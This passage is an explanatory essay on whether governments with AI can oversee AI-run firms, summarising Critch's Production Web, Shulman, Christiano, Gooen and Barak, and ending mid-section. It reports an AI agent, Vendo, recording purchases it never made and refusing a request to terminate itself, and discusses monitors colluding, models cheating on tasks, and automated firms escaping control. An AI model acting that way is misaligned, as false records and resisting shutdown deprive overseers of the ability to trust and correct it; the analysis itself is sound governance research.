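# Can governments equipped with AI keep pace with AI-run firms?

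## What keeping pace would require

Governments regulate companies by making rules, watching whether companies follow them and acting against those that do not. Most of this work relies on companies being run by human managers who make decisions at a human pace, leave records that officials can read and answer for what they did. Companies are now handing some of those decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), which can act faster than officials can review and for reasons that officials may be unable to reconstruct. Regulators can also adopt AI, but researchers in AI governance disagree on whether that would let regulators follow what such companies do and stop them when they break the law.

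The debate took its present form in forum exchanges in the spring of 2021. On 31 March the AI researcher Andrew Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which automated companies trade with one another until people no longer control the economy. Readers argued with him in the comments, and a week later Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, answered with his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. The exchanges contain three positions. The first is that governments will also have honest and capable AI advisers, who will help them foresee and suppress dangerous conduct by firms. The second, held by Critch, is that competition will eventually put firms beyond regulators' reach, whichever company, bank or government takes each step. The third is Christiano's story, in which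 AI systems supervise other AI systems well for some time, until people can no longer check whether the good results they see are real.

### How far companies have moved

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever legally owns it. These are daily decisions such as what to stock, what to charge, whom to hire, and when to give a customer a refund. The owner may still choose what the business is for. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study of British and European regulation, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the AI. A system with solution autonomy chooses its own means, can recruit other AI systems to help, and acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making payments.

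A few very small businesses meet this description or come close. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, has bought three digital businesses and runs them with Steve-001, a network of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions). Under the plan it announced in July 2026, the AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and human involvement would shrink over time (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported mixed results by November, based on figures that Skyfall supplied. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business and was still 3% below its level at purchase at another, while the third business was too new to assess. During a routine website update, two of the agents kept passing the same job back and forth, because neither took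 responsibility and one lacked the access to do it. The system then changed its own rules and added an agent to settle such disputes.

People still have a role in these businesses. In Stanciuc's account, a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. In Skyfall AI's press release, the owner makes the business-critical decisions. The difference between approving decisions and making them could be large in practice. Reed and colleagues warn that people who only approve an AI system's recommendations may at some point stop exercising judgement and approve whatever it recommends.

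Andon Labs, another startup, claims to have gone further. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company began with a vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic and within about a year had moved on to a shop in the same city and a café in Sweden. A lead agent directs others that handle procurement, logistics and customer messages. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of the shop's AI manager, lists what the manager controls: the bank account, purchasing, inventory, hiring, staff schedules and contact with suppliers. The manager cannot stock shelves, so the shop's two full-time workers do that, under contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

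Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, says that these businesses have no human decision-makers, but he concedes that the AI does better with simpler businesses. In a trial with about 25 editors and reporters, an Andon agent named Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline. Petersson guesses that AI could already replace the people who run a vending business, and could replace those at a company like Walmart in two years and those in health care in five, though he is judging his own product. Skyfall's theme-park simulator, published in late 2025, gives some reason for caution, because human players ran the park several times better than the leading AI agents of the time.

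AI-run firms exist at the scale of a corner shop or a small software product, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from their founders. The owners still legally own these firms and can change their goals, so a regulator has someone to contact. A large firm would be harder to regulate if its owners understood its daily conduct little better than the regulator did, and the debate is mainly about this case.

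### Five steps from violation to sanction

To stop a firm from doing harm, a government has to get through five steps:

1. Observe: collect data on what the firm does, from filings, payment records, inspections and complaints.
2. Judge: work out whether the conduct is lawful and safe.
3. Forecast: estimate what the firm will do next and how much harm will follow if nobody intervenes.
4. Decide: have an official or a court with the authority to do so choose a measure.
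5. Sanction: make the measure bite, so that the firm pays, changes its conduct or stops.

The first two together are oversight. The last is enforcement, which can be a legal order or, if the firm ignores it, physical force.

An AI-run firm can make any of these steps harder. Vendo's false entries are a small example at the first step, since an inspector who relied on the agent's notes would have believed that the goods were bought. At the second step, Reed and colleagues point out that regulators need to know why a failure happened, and that AI systems' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable. When an employee breaks a rule, the employer can often find the cause and correct it, and the regulator can warn other firms about it. An AI agent's conduct shifts with circumstances, so the regulator learns less from one failure about how to prevent the next. Firms may also be reluctant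 to help, because careful monitoring produces evidence against them, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance.

Regulators can also use supervisory technology, which is software for collecting data, detecting violations and investigating. It can process far more information than any staff of inspectors could, but it helps mostly with these early steps of enforcement. A regulator still falls behind if it spots a violation within the hour but waits two months for a ruling, or if it wins the ruling but cannot find the money it is owed.

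### What a delay costs

The enforcement lag is the time from the start of a violation to the moment a sanction takes effect. It matters most when the harmful activity is growing. If the activity doubles every *d* days and the lag is *L* days, then over the lag it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

If an activity doubles every 30 days and the government takes 90 days to stop it, the activity will have grown to eight times its original size. If harm is proportional to activity, the total harm over those 90 days will be about 300 times the first day's harm, compared with 90 times if the activity had stayed level.

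The growth factor depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*. If automation lets the firm expand twice as fast, so that the activity doubles every 15 days, the same 90-day lag gives a factor of 64. The regulator then has to cut its lag to 45 days to get back to 8. Keeping pace, in this sense, means shortening the lag at least in proportion to the doubling time.

The lag is the total time taken by all the steps, so speeding up one of them may change little. The table compares two reforms using an invented but not unrealistic breakdown of a 90-day lag, with the doubling time held at 30 days.

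| Step | Days at the start | First three steps ten times faster | Last two steps twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Judge | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Forecast | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Decide | 35 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Sanction | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Total lag | 90 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| Growth of the activity | 8 times | 4.8 times | 3.8 times |

Making analysis ten times faster shortens the lag less here than making procedure twice as fast, but this depends on how the lag is divided among the steps. Where a violation goes unnoticed for a year, observation accounts for nearly all of the lag, and better detection is the best investment. A good forecast takes days off several steps at once, because officials can prepare a measure before the violation starts.

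The formula has limits. No activity doubles forever, since a fraud runs out of victims and a product runs out of buyers. Many violations do not grow at all. If a factory dumps the same amount of waste every week, the damage rises only in proportion to the lag. At the other extreme, some processes move so fast that no sanction could arrive in time. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take high-frequency trading as the precedent for an economy of AI agents. Trading algorithms respond to the market in fractions of a second, and they are usually thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe collapse. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to be in place beforehand, because people will often be unable to oversee such agents in real time.

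### When a penalty deters

A late sanction can still do good if the prospect of it keeps firms from breaking the law in the first place. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard treatment in 1968. In its simplest form a firm compares the gain from a violation, *G*, with a penalty, *F*, that it will have to pay with probability *p*. The law deters the firm if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

For a gain of 10 million dollars and a fine of 50 million, the probability of a fine has to exceed 10/50, or 20%, to deter the firm. This assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome and keeps its gain even when it pays the fine. If the authorities also take back the gain, the threshold drops to 10/60, or about 17%.

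The probability depends on the whole chain, just as the lag does. Imagine a regulator that detects half of all violations, judges 80% of those correctly, acts on 70% of those it judges correctly, and collects the fine in 60% of the cases where it acts. The probability is then about 17%, too low to deter the firm in the first example. Better software that raised detection to 90% would lift it to 30%, which is enough to deter the firm. But if the firm can keep its money where the state collects only one fine in ten, even perfect detection leaves the probability under 6%.

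Delay also weakens deterrence because the gain from a violation can grow in the meantime. If the gain grows with the activity, and the activity doubles every 30 days, a gain of 10 million becomes 80 million over a 90-day lag. A fixed fine of 50 million would then fail to deter the firm even if it were certain to be imposed. Legislators can respond by tying fines to profits or turnover, though a firm can't pay more than it owns.

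Becker's condition also assumes that someone weighs the fine. In an AI-run firm, the AI mostly does this, and Reed and colleagues note that an agent developed elsewhere may have a very different tolerance for risk than the firm using it, and that this difference is hard to find and fix. A fine large enough to frighten the owners may have little effect on an agent whose instructions mention only revenue. The owners then have to change the instructions, and the time this takes is part of the lag.

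### One-to-one alignment

Much of the argument assumes that AI systems serve the people who use them. An aligned assistant is an AI system that tries to do what its user wants and does not deceive that user. One-to-one alignment is this relationship between one system and one person or organisation. It does not guarantee any particular outcome when many such pairs compete or bargain with one another. It also does not guarantee lawful behaviour, because an assistant aligned with a fraudster will help with the fraud.

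A rogue firm is an AI-run firm that breaks the law or acts against its owners' or the public's interests, and resists correction. Such a firm can therefore arise with or without a failure of alignment. Either its AI systems do what the owners want and the owners want something harmful, or the systems have stopped doing what the owners want. The two can be hard to tell apart. In the trial with journalists, Vendo refused a request to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. The request came from a member of the magazine's staff, not from Andon Labs, so the refusal does not show whether the agent would have defied its owner.

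The debate usually assumes one-to-one alignment for firms, meaning that each company's AI systems do what their owners want. If the systems defied their owners, that alone could explain a disaster, and the obvious remedy would be to build better systems. Setting that case aside lets the debate focus on Critch's claim that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough, because competitive pressure pushes towards the same outcome whichever of them carries out each step. Firms also have a commercial reason to want assistants that follow instructions.

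The same assumption applies to governments because they could buy or build the same technology. A regulator whose assistant lied to it would be worse off than one with no assistant, and would lose at the first of the five steps. The assumption is still a strong one for both firms and governments, since alignment comes in degrees. An assistant that acts as its user wishes in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000 goes against that user about a hundred times in every million.

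## The case that aligned assistants keep governments in control

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about how advanced AI could change politics and the economy, argued in 2021, in the comments under Critch's post, that aligned assistants would keep governments in control. He accepts that competition tempts companies to give unreliable AI systems too much freedom. But he thinks it would be very hard for this to lead to the disasters the post describes unless one-to-one alignment failed badly for both governments and companies. He argues that governments with aligned assistants would foresee the danger, and that they already have the power to stop it.

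### A few governments with the power to act

Shulman starts from the concentration of economic power. He put yearly output at more than 20 trillion dollars for the United States, more than 40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan combined, and more than 14 trillion for China, in a world economy of more than 130 trillion. On these figures, the allied countries and China together produce a little over 40% of the world's output. However, the figures seem to mix two measures. The national totals match output at market exchange rates, while 130 trillion is close to the world total at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, the world produced roughly 85 trillion dollars in 2020, so the combined share was closer to two thirds. Shulman adds that the AI and computing industries are even more concentrated, with only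 a couple of leading chip firms.

These governments already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons, and Shulman expects a similar motive to make them act here, since leaders who ignored the danger would die with everyone else.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a post from March 2025, examines the legal side of this premise for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. It argues that American laws on exporting military technology are broad enough for the government to threaten a developer with legal action. Officials could also start informally, by visiting a laboratory and asking to follow its progress, long before taking control of anything. The author claims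 no legal expertise and relied partly on AI chatbots for this analysis. In the post's historical precedents, governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, slowed missile technology somewhat, and failed to control cryptography. Cryptography may be the closest precedent for a small AI-run firm, because anyone with a copy of the software can run it. A large firm also needs data centres, suppliers and usually buildings, which officials can find.

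The next premise depends on alignment. Shulman argues that if a government's AI will not blatantly lie about a coming catastrophe, it will tell leaders what is likely to follow from a conflict between states or from an unregulated haven, a jurisdiction that attracts firms by not enforcing rules that others enforce. Companies and other organisations that influence governments would get the same warning from their own assistants. Leaders would not need to care about foreigners or future generations to act on the warning. Shulman contrasts this with climate policy, where a country has to pay now for benefits that go mostly to other people.

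Within a country, the advisers would also identify and help suppress attempts by an AI company or its products to overthrow the government. This part of the argument gives less reason to expect action against an AI-run firm that evades tax or cheats its customers, because no leader's life depends on stopping it.

Shulman thinks the countries able to force a slowdown are few enough to bargain with one another. They could also give up a lot of resources and speed for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. A great power that gave up a fifth of its AI capacity for safety would still have eight times the capacity of a rival that started with a tenth as much and took no precautions.

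Shulman makes an exception for the possibility that AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers in AI capability, or in weapons of mass destruction, before the great powers can block it. Any bargain would then involve more parties, and the great powers would lose the advantage that lets them be cautious. He also concedes that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thinks they probably would not. He concludes that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove a "supermajority" of the risk, but a substantial amount could remain.

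### Advice that leaders can trust

Shulman later explained what such advisers would do in more detail in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thinks honest AI advisers could have prevented or greatly reduced.

Experts had warned for years of a pandemic like Covid-19, and Shulman puts its cost at more than 10 trillion dollars. He argues that spending as much as 100 billion dollars a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. He attributes much of the failure to officials' incentives. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to protect their careers. The CDC, the American public health agency, stopped other laboratories from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty. European governments haggled over vaccine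 prices and, by his estimate, lost 10 or 100 dollars for every dollar they saved.

An adviser with a public record of honesty would change these incentives. If things went badly, officials who had followed its advice could point to it, and those who had ignored it would look worse. The adviser could also explain the problem in terms of what a leader already cared about. Shulman imagines one telling President Trump which delays in vaccine trials were reducing his chances of re-election, and which rules or people to change.

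The same effect could help with AI-run firms. An official who suspects a large company of breaking the law may hesitate to halt its business, since a mistake would be expensive and public. Trusted advice could speed up the decision, which was the longest step in the invented 90-day case above.

Officials would first need a reason to trust the adviser. Shulman gives the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, its maker, and receives a proposal that suits OpenAI. He says society may need to do a lot of work on testing and verifying AI advice, and that this ability has to grow faster than the use of AI for propaganda. He hopes AI systems will be easier to inspect than human advisers. Reed and colleagues warn that AI systems give unreliable explanations of their own decisions, which suggests that inspecting an AI adviser will take more than asking for its reasons.

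Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised several objections. Some social questions may be impossible to answer without experiments, however intelligent the AI adviser is. Many people distrust even sources with excellent track records. Politics is also partly a contest for power, so an opposition party could ask its own AI adviser how to delay a vaccine until after an election.

Shulman replied that some people already forecast political and social events better than others, so there is something to learn, and that AI would put far more effort into learning it. On trust, he pointed out that his examples mostly need people in power to listen. The objection about power seems harder to answer. Honest advice helps most when everyone with influence would lose from the same disaster, as in the extinction scenarios of 2021, and less when a firm's violation makes money for people the government needs.

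### What it costs to keep human values

Shulman's argument requires that governments can be cautious without losing too much by it. Paul Christiano argued in the same thread that they would lose little. In the scenario under dispute, companies that care only about growth outcompete those that spend money on anything else. Christiano answered that an aligned company would also automate, trade and invest as efficiently as it could, then give the proceeds to its shareholders to spend as they liked.

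Christiano illustrated the cost with an example about saving. Suppose people save 99% on average and you save only 95%, because you spend a little more on living well. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, your share of it will have fallen by about half. He did not show his working, and the result depends on what the savings rates are percentages of.

If people save a percentage of their income, and growth is proportional to saving, then your wealth grows at 95/99 of the average rate. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, your wealth grows by a factor of

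10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900.

Your share falls to about 69% of its original size, a loss of slightly less than a third.

Christiano's larger loss appears if people save a percentage of everything they own and invest it in rounds. After *n* rounds your share has shrunk by a factor of

(95/99)^*n*.

Losing half takes about 17 rounds. The economy has to grow by about 72% per round to grow 10,000-fold in that time. The table shows how much this matters.

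| What people save from | Growth of the economy per round | Rounds to grow 10,000-fold | Your share at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, with growth proportional to saving | Any | Any | 69% |
| Total wealth | 100% | 13 | 58% |
| Total wealth | 72% | 17 | 50% |
| Total wealth | 10% | 97 | 2% |

The last row shows that Christiano's conclusion would fail for someone who spent 5% of their wealth every round in a slowly growing economy while others spent 1%. He probably didn't have this case in mind, since he was discussing a period of rapid growth.

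People's wealth can also grow enormously while their share of the total falls. In the income version, it still grows almost 7,000-fold. To keep consuming as much as the whole economy produces today, people would need only a ten-thousandth of its output by the end. This is why Christiano thinks people can meet their needs while saving nearly as much as anyone else. If they spent half their income on those needs throughout, their share would fall to about 1% of its original size, but their wealth would still grow about a hundredfold.

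Christiano adds that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and that wars redistribute more wealth than differences in saving do. A smaller share is tolerable only if those with larger shares cannot seize it, which his example assumes. He says himself that competition would do harm mainly through war and insecure property rights. He also limits the claim to a world where one-to-one alignment is not too hard. If aligned systems were much slower or more expensive than unaligned ones, using them could cost far more than a few points of saving. Critch agrees that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but he disputes that the cost is small in the early years of competition.

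### Matching a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) had earlier proposed a more general reason why people with aligned AI should be able to keep up. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, he supposes that a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous strategy and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want.

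Suppose rogue firms begin with 1% of the world's resources and people with equally capable aligned AI hold the rest. Under the assumption, the rogue firms should end with about 1%. A government would not have to foresee every method a rogue firm might use to grow, because the government and its allies could grow just as fast.

Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in arguments, and he acknowledged ways it could be false. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned him about several of them in the comments. Influence may be worth less if it comes too late, so people could match a rival's resources and still not get what they want. People who care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does will invest less in it. Christiano expected this to give the AI a one-time advantage, but Dai replied that even one such advantage could make people lose much of the future's potential value.

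Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An assistant that defers to its user even when the user is wrong may reject a plan that a less obedient system would carry out. Christiano answered that the user would not have to choose the plan. An owner could tell the assistant to make money while keeping the owner in control of the company and its profits. This answer works better for an investor than for a regulator, who may have to justify each coercive measure to a court.

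Christiano worried that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Owners of AI-run firms could do this by keeping a profitable system without asking how it makes money, so no dramatic takeover would be needed.

A firm may also gain by fraud or bribery, which a government that keeps to the law cannot copy. The government has to rely instead on powers that firms lack, such as taxing, searching and arresting. Some dangerous strategies do not aim at influence, and copying them would not help. If a rogue firm can release a pathogen, being able to release one too does not protect the government.

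### Leaving cooperation to the assistants

Even if each assistant is aligned with its user, the assistants may fail to reach agreements that would benefit all their users, so Critch wants more research on cooperation. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the thread that people could delegate this research to their aligned systems. She also argued that a system not built to cooperate would have a reason to redesign itself to do so if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same, since systems that can make deals gain from them. She called this plausible and said that it needed more study.

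Another commenter described how it might happen in a company. An automated chief executive could tell its board where the race among companies was heading and propose a joint plan with its rivals. Automated chief executives at other companies would probably reach similar conclusions independently, so the first company to approach its rivals would find some of them already interested.

A company that proposes a deal cannot make its rivals keep it, and competition law may forbid the deal. A government can permit the deal and punish those who break it. Cooperation among assistants could therefore support governments that can still enforce rules, but it is a weaker substitute for enforcement where governments cannot. Shulman agrees that aligned systems could do the technical work once they are smart enough. In his view, the more important coordination problems come earlier, among the people developing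 these systems.

### Using AI to watch AI and officials

Other versions of the argument concern everyday oversight. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting and decision-making researcher, proposes using AI to bring organisations up to standards that people cannot meet alone. In his example, a team of 20 people must never take bribes or deceive anyone. For the whole team to have a 99.99% chance of staying honest, each member must be about 99.9995% reliable, assuming members act independently. Gooen thinks ordinary supervision cannot achieve this. AI monitors could come closer because they can watch continuously, and because people can test them thoroughly beforehand and watch them in turn.

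Gooen would start with limited systems that flag misconduct but have no executive power. Governments would then let AI companies develop more dangerous technology only if they met high standards of conduct. To meet them, the companies would build better monitoring tools. Regulators and auditors would adopt these tools and use them to set the next standards, and the process would repeat, so the regulated companies would help pay for the regulators' technology.

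Gooen's proposal addresses the problem that officials may be corrupt or incompetent, which Shulman's argument largely leaves out. It relies on reasonable people to implement it and on independent auditors who try to break the system. Gooen warns that flawed tools could make officials less vigilant. His reliability figures are goals, and he does not describe any system that has reached them.

Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, makes a similar case for AI monitors but worries more about the government that uses them. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, fears that a small group could use AI to seize power. He wants legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models too, so that they can check what powerful institutions do. AI monitors have some advantages over human inspectors. Nobody can hide wrongdoing from them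 by producing too many documents to read. Their operators can erase their memories, so a monitor could examine secret material that no outside inspector would be allowed to see.

Barak's case depends on what he calls bounded misalignment. Current models make mistakes and cheat on tasks, but he believes that their failures usually relate to the task, and that they do not generally pretend to do one job while pursuing an unrelated goal. If this holds, an AI monitor will not collude with the system it watches, and an overseer can catch more violations by adding monitors. If each monitor misses 30% of violations and their errors are independent, three monitors together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three have the same blind spot, or all collude with the firm's AI, they still miss 30% or more.

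A regulator that feared scheming would have to use older and weaker models as monitors, because it could trust them more. If misalignment is bounded, the monitor can be as strong as the system it watches, or stronger, for instance because the regulator gives it more computing power. Barak argues that defenders can win many kinds of contest if they have more computing power than attackers and use it wisely. Shulman's premise about concentration is similar, but it concerns economic output instead of computing power.

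Barak describes bounded misalignment as his impression of models in mid-2026, and he says scheming could emerge as they become more capable. He also notes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, so rulings could stay slow even where detection speeds up.

### Where the case could fail

The arithmetic of saving holds given its assumptions, but most of the case consists of empirical claims, and Shulman's argument needs several of them to be true together. If four independent premises each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

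| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| A few powers keep a large lead in AI, computing and weapons. | Capable systems become cheap enough for small firms or countries to match them. |
| Governments' assistants are honest, even about the companies that made them. | The systems deceive their users in ways that tests do not detect. |
| Honest assistants foresee serious harm early. | The assistants sincerely give wrong forecasts, or firms act faster than anyone can respond. |
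| Leaders believe the warnings and act on them. | Leaders distrust the source or profit from the violation, or the harm falls on people with little influence. |
| The great powers can agree on limits and keep to them. | Each expects the others to cheat, or prefers a gamble on winning. |
| Meeting human needs costs little in competition. | Aligned systems are much less productive, or growing firms can take other people's property. |
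| Lawful actors can match a rogue firm's growth. | The most profitable strategies require breaking the law, or an early lead is decisive. |
| AI monitors do not collude or share blind spots. | Monitors and the systems they watch fail in the same cases. |

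## The case that governments fall behind anyway

Critch's argument applies even if governments have AI. He thinks competition rewards whoever hands decisions to machines fastest, and that companies, banks and whole countries would face this pressure. He first made the case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, through several versions of a story he calls the Production Web. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell revised it in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies.

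### The Production Web

The story begins with technology companies selling "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. The software spreads through nearly every industry, and in some companies it replaces the chief executive. One company then develops a version that can do software engineering, including upgrading the management assistant.

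Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Life improves at this stage in almost every country. Goods are cheap, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on. Companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices, and almost all of them eventually automate or close.

Automated companies also close deals faster, so they prefer to trade with one another. A group of them in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight begins trading with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can supply everything they need without any outside company, though they still sell cheap goods to everyone else.

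Nobody chose exactly what these companies aim at. Their software learned its goals by imitating human business leaders, and it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Regulators try to audit the companies but learn little, because there are few records that people can easily read. In the 2021 version, the companies have also abandoned banks for purely digital currencies because banks are too slow. Courts don't help much either, because competition law tests whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are getting more goods at lower prices.

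Even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs, and the companies have made their facilities very hard to attack. The companies no longer gain anything from keeping people content, and they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive. In the 2023 version, people may still be able to shut the companies down, but doing so would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine. Otherwise the story ends in war or extinction.

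Critch and Russell compare AI-run firms with the oil and tobacco industries, which people built but governments have found very difficult to regulate, partly because oil companies interfered with regulation in many countries. An AI industry could interfere much more quickly. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco, so this precedent is better evidence that governments will take a long time to regulate AI-run firms than that they will never manage it. Critch and Russell also describe American food and drug regulation as a success. It relies on strict testing, and on shops and pharmacies keeping records that people can read. Similar rules for AI-run firms would have to be in place before the firms became too important to shut down.

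### The same ending with different actors

Critch told the story in four versions, which differ in who automates first and how governments respond.

| Version | What happens | Why governments fail |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers before engineers, and companies leave the banks. | Auditors have no usable payment records. |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers before managers. | The same as above. |
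| Banks adapt | Banks automate and keep their customers, and governments demand detailed reports. | Countries with looser rules prosper, and stricter countries follow them or fall behind. |
| Autonomous organisations | Organisations run by software make deals with most large companies within months. | The changes look beneficial, so officials act slowly. |

The version in which banks adapt is the most relevant to regulators, because in it regulators respond. They require companies and banks to report regularly on what they spend, how the spending serves the company's goals, and how those goals benefit society. But some countries attract companies by asking for less, and their economies boom. When citizens elsewhere ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

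In the fastest version, a fictional company releases tools for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by software that makes payments automatically on a shared digital ledger. These DAOs negotiate business deals and keep a share of the profits. There are dozens within 60 days, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. By the end of the first year their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, and many homeowners receive free cars and yachts so that they won't call for regulation as house prices fall. Some officials worry, but nobody seems to be getting hurt, unlike in a pandemic.

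This is a difficult case for Shulman's argument that honest AI advisers would prompt leaders to act. The advisers would have to use a forecast to persuade leaders to oppose something voters love.

In the second year of the story, the DAOs start building factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more per day. If none shut down, their number would multiply by six every day, and one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Growth would be slower than this because factories close when their local resources run out, but an enforcement lag of even a few weeks would still be far too long. Critch takes no position on how fast such events could really happen.

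### Agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls a process robust if it tends to reach the same outcome even when someone disturbs it, and agent-agnostic if it tends to do so whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets to the restaurant.

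In another of his stories, two countries each threaten to destroy the other if their sensors detect an attack. One detection system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. This happens whether a machine launches the weapons by itself or an official launches them after a false report.

A robust process needs something that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on in a cold room. Critch calls this a control loop. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure to produce. A company that keeps people in charge is slower and more expensive, so it loses customers until it automates or closes. If a bank stays slow, companies move their money to an automated bank or stop using banks.

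Shutting down the most reckless company would therefore achieve little. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure while also working to make each AI system safe, but he leaves the question of how much pressure is tolerable to further research. He also thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for something like a market in regulation, where competition would produce better ways of controlling AI risks.

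One reader objected that the control loop is weaker than Critch assumes, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. Critch himself cites policy research that found competition has sometimes raised safety standards. Air travel may be an example, since an airline with a poor safety record loses passengers. Competition improves safety only where customers can see the danger and avoid it by switching companies.

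### Falling behind once

Critch uses the different versions to argue that, for the automated companies to become independent of people, it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments lose track of them, "only that they fall behind eventually". His claim depends on governments falling behind, and the stories describe ways this could happen without showing that it will.

The claim is worrying mainly if governments that fall behind can never catch up. Suppose a government has a 2% chance each year of losing control of its AI-run firms. If the loss is permanent, the chance that it has happened passes one half after about 35 years and keeps rising towards certainty. But if a government that has lost control has a 20% chance each year of regaining it, then in the long run it is behind only about

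2 / (2 + 20) ≈ 9%

of the time. The figures are invented, but they show why Critch's stories need companies that nobody can shut down. "When" also matters more than he suggests, because a government that expects to lose control in 30 years has time to change the conditions that would cause it.

### Why boards would stop checking

Critics in the comments asked Critch why companies with aligned AI would take part in any of this. He answered with a story about a board of directors and its automated chief executive. At first the two meet regularly, and the board corrects the system when it drifts from what the board wants. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down, so it tells the system to act without meeting first more and more often. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the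 others would stop, but none can get its rivals to agree.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory example of how individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off. The table gives invented figures for what a company is worth to its owners, depending on what it and its only rival do.

| | Rival keeps the meetings | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the meetings | 10 | 4 |
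| Company drops them | 12 | 6 |

The company gains 2 by dropping the meetings, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore drop them and get 6 each, although they would each get 10 if both kept them.

A government can solve this problem by penalizing companies that drop the meetings. If both companies expect to lose more than 2 in penalties, both will keep them. A board that has heard its chief executive's warning would have a reason to lobby for such a law, because it would bind the company's rivals too. Critch's example shows why companies might not restrain themselves, but he still has to explain why governments would not restrain them.

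The version in which banks adapt offers one explanation. Countries choosing how strictly to regulate could face the same table, and no higher government can punish them. But the table omits some ways to avoid this problem. Countries deal with one another repeatedly, so each can retaliate if another loosens its rules. Shulman also thinks the powers that matter are few enough to bargain. Christiano adds that countries with low taxes would pull ahead very slowly.

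### Growth too gradual to regulate

Critch's other explanation is that no single step would alarm anyone. He imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group of businesses starts to value efficiency and power above everything else. The group's methods make its host culture more productive, but each change is too small for leaders to call a meeting. By the time the host culture threatens to dominate its rival, the host's leaders can no longer suppress the group. The rival then allows a similar group to form so that it can keep up.

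Christiano asked why businesses that care only about power would outgrow those that care about people but still invest. As in his savings example, he thinks the effect would be far too slow to matter. A simple calculation shows how much the speed depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose the new business culture starts with 1% of the economy and grows by a fixed percentage relative to the rest each year.

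| Yearly growth relative to the rest | Years to reach half of the economy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 10% | 48 |
| 50% | 11 |

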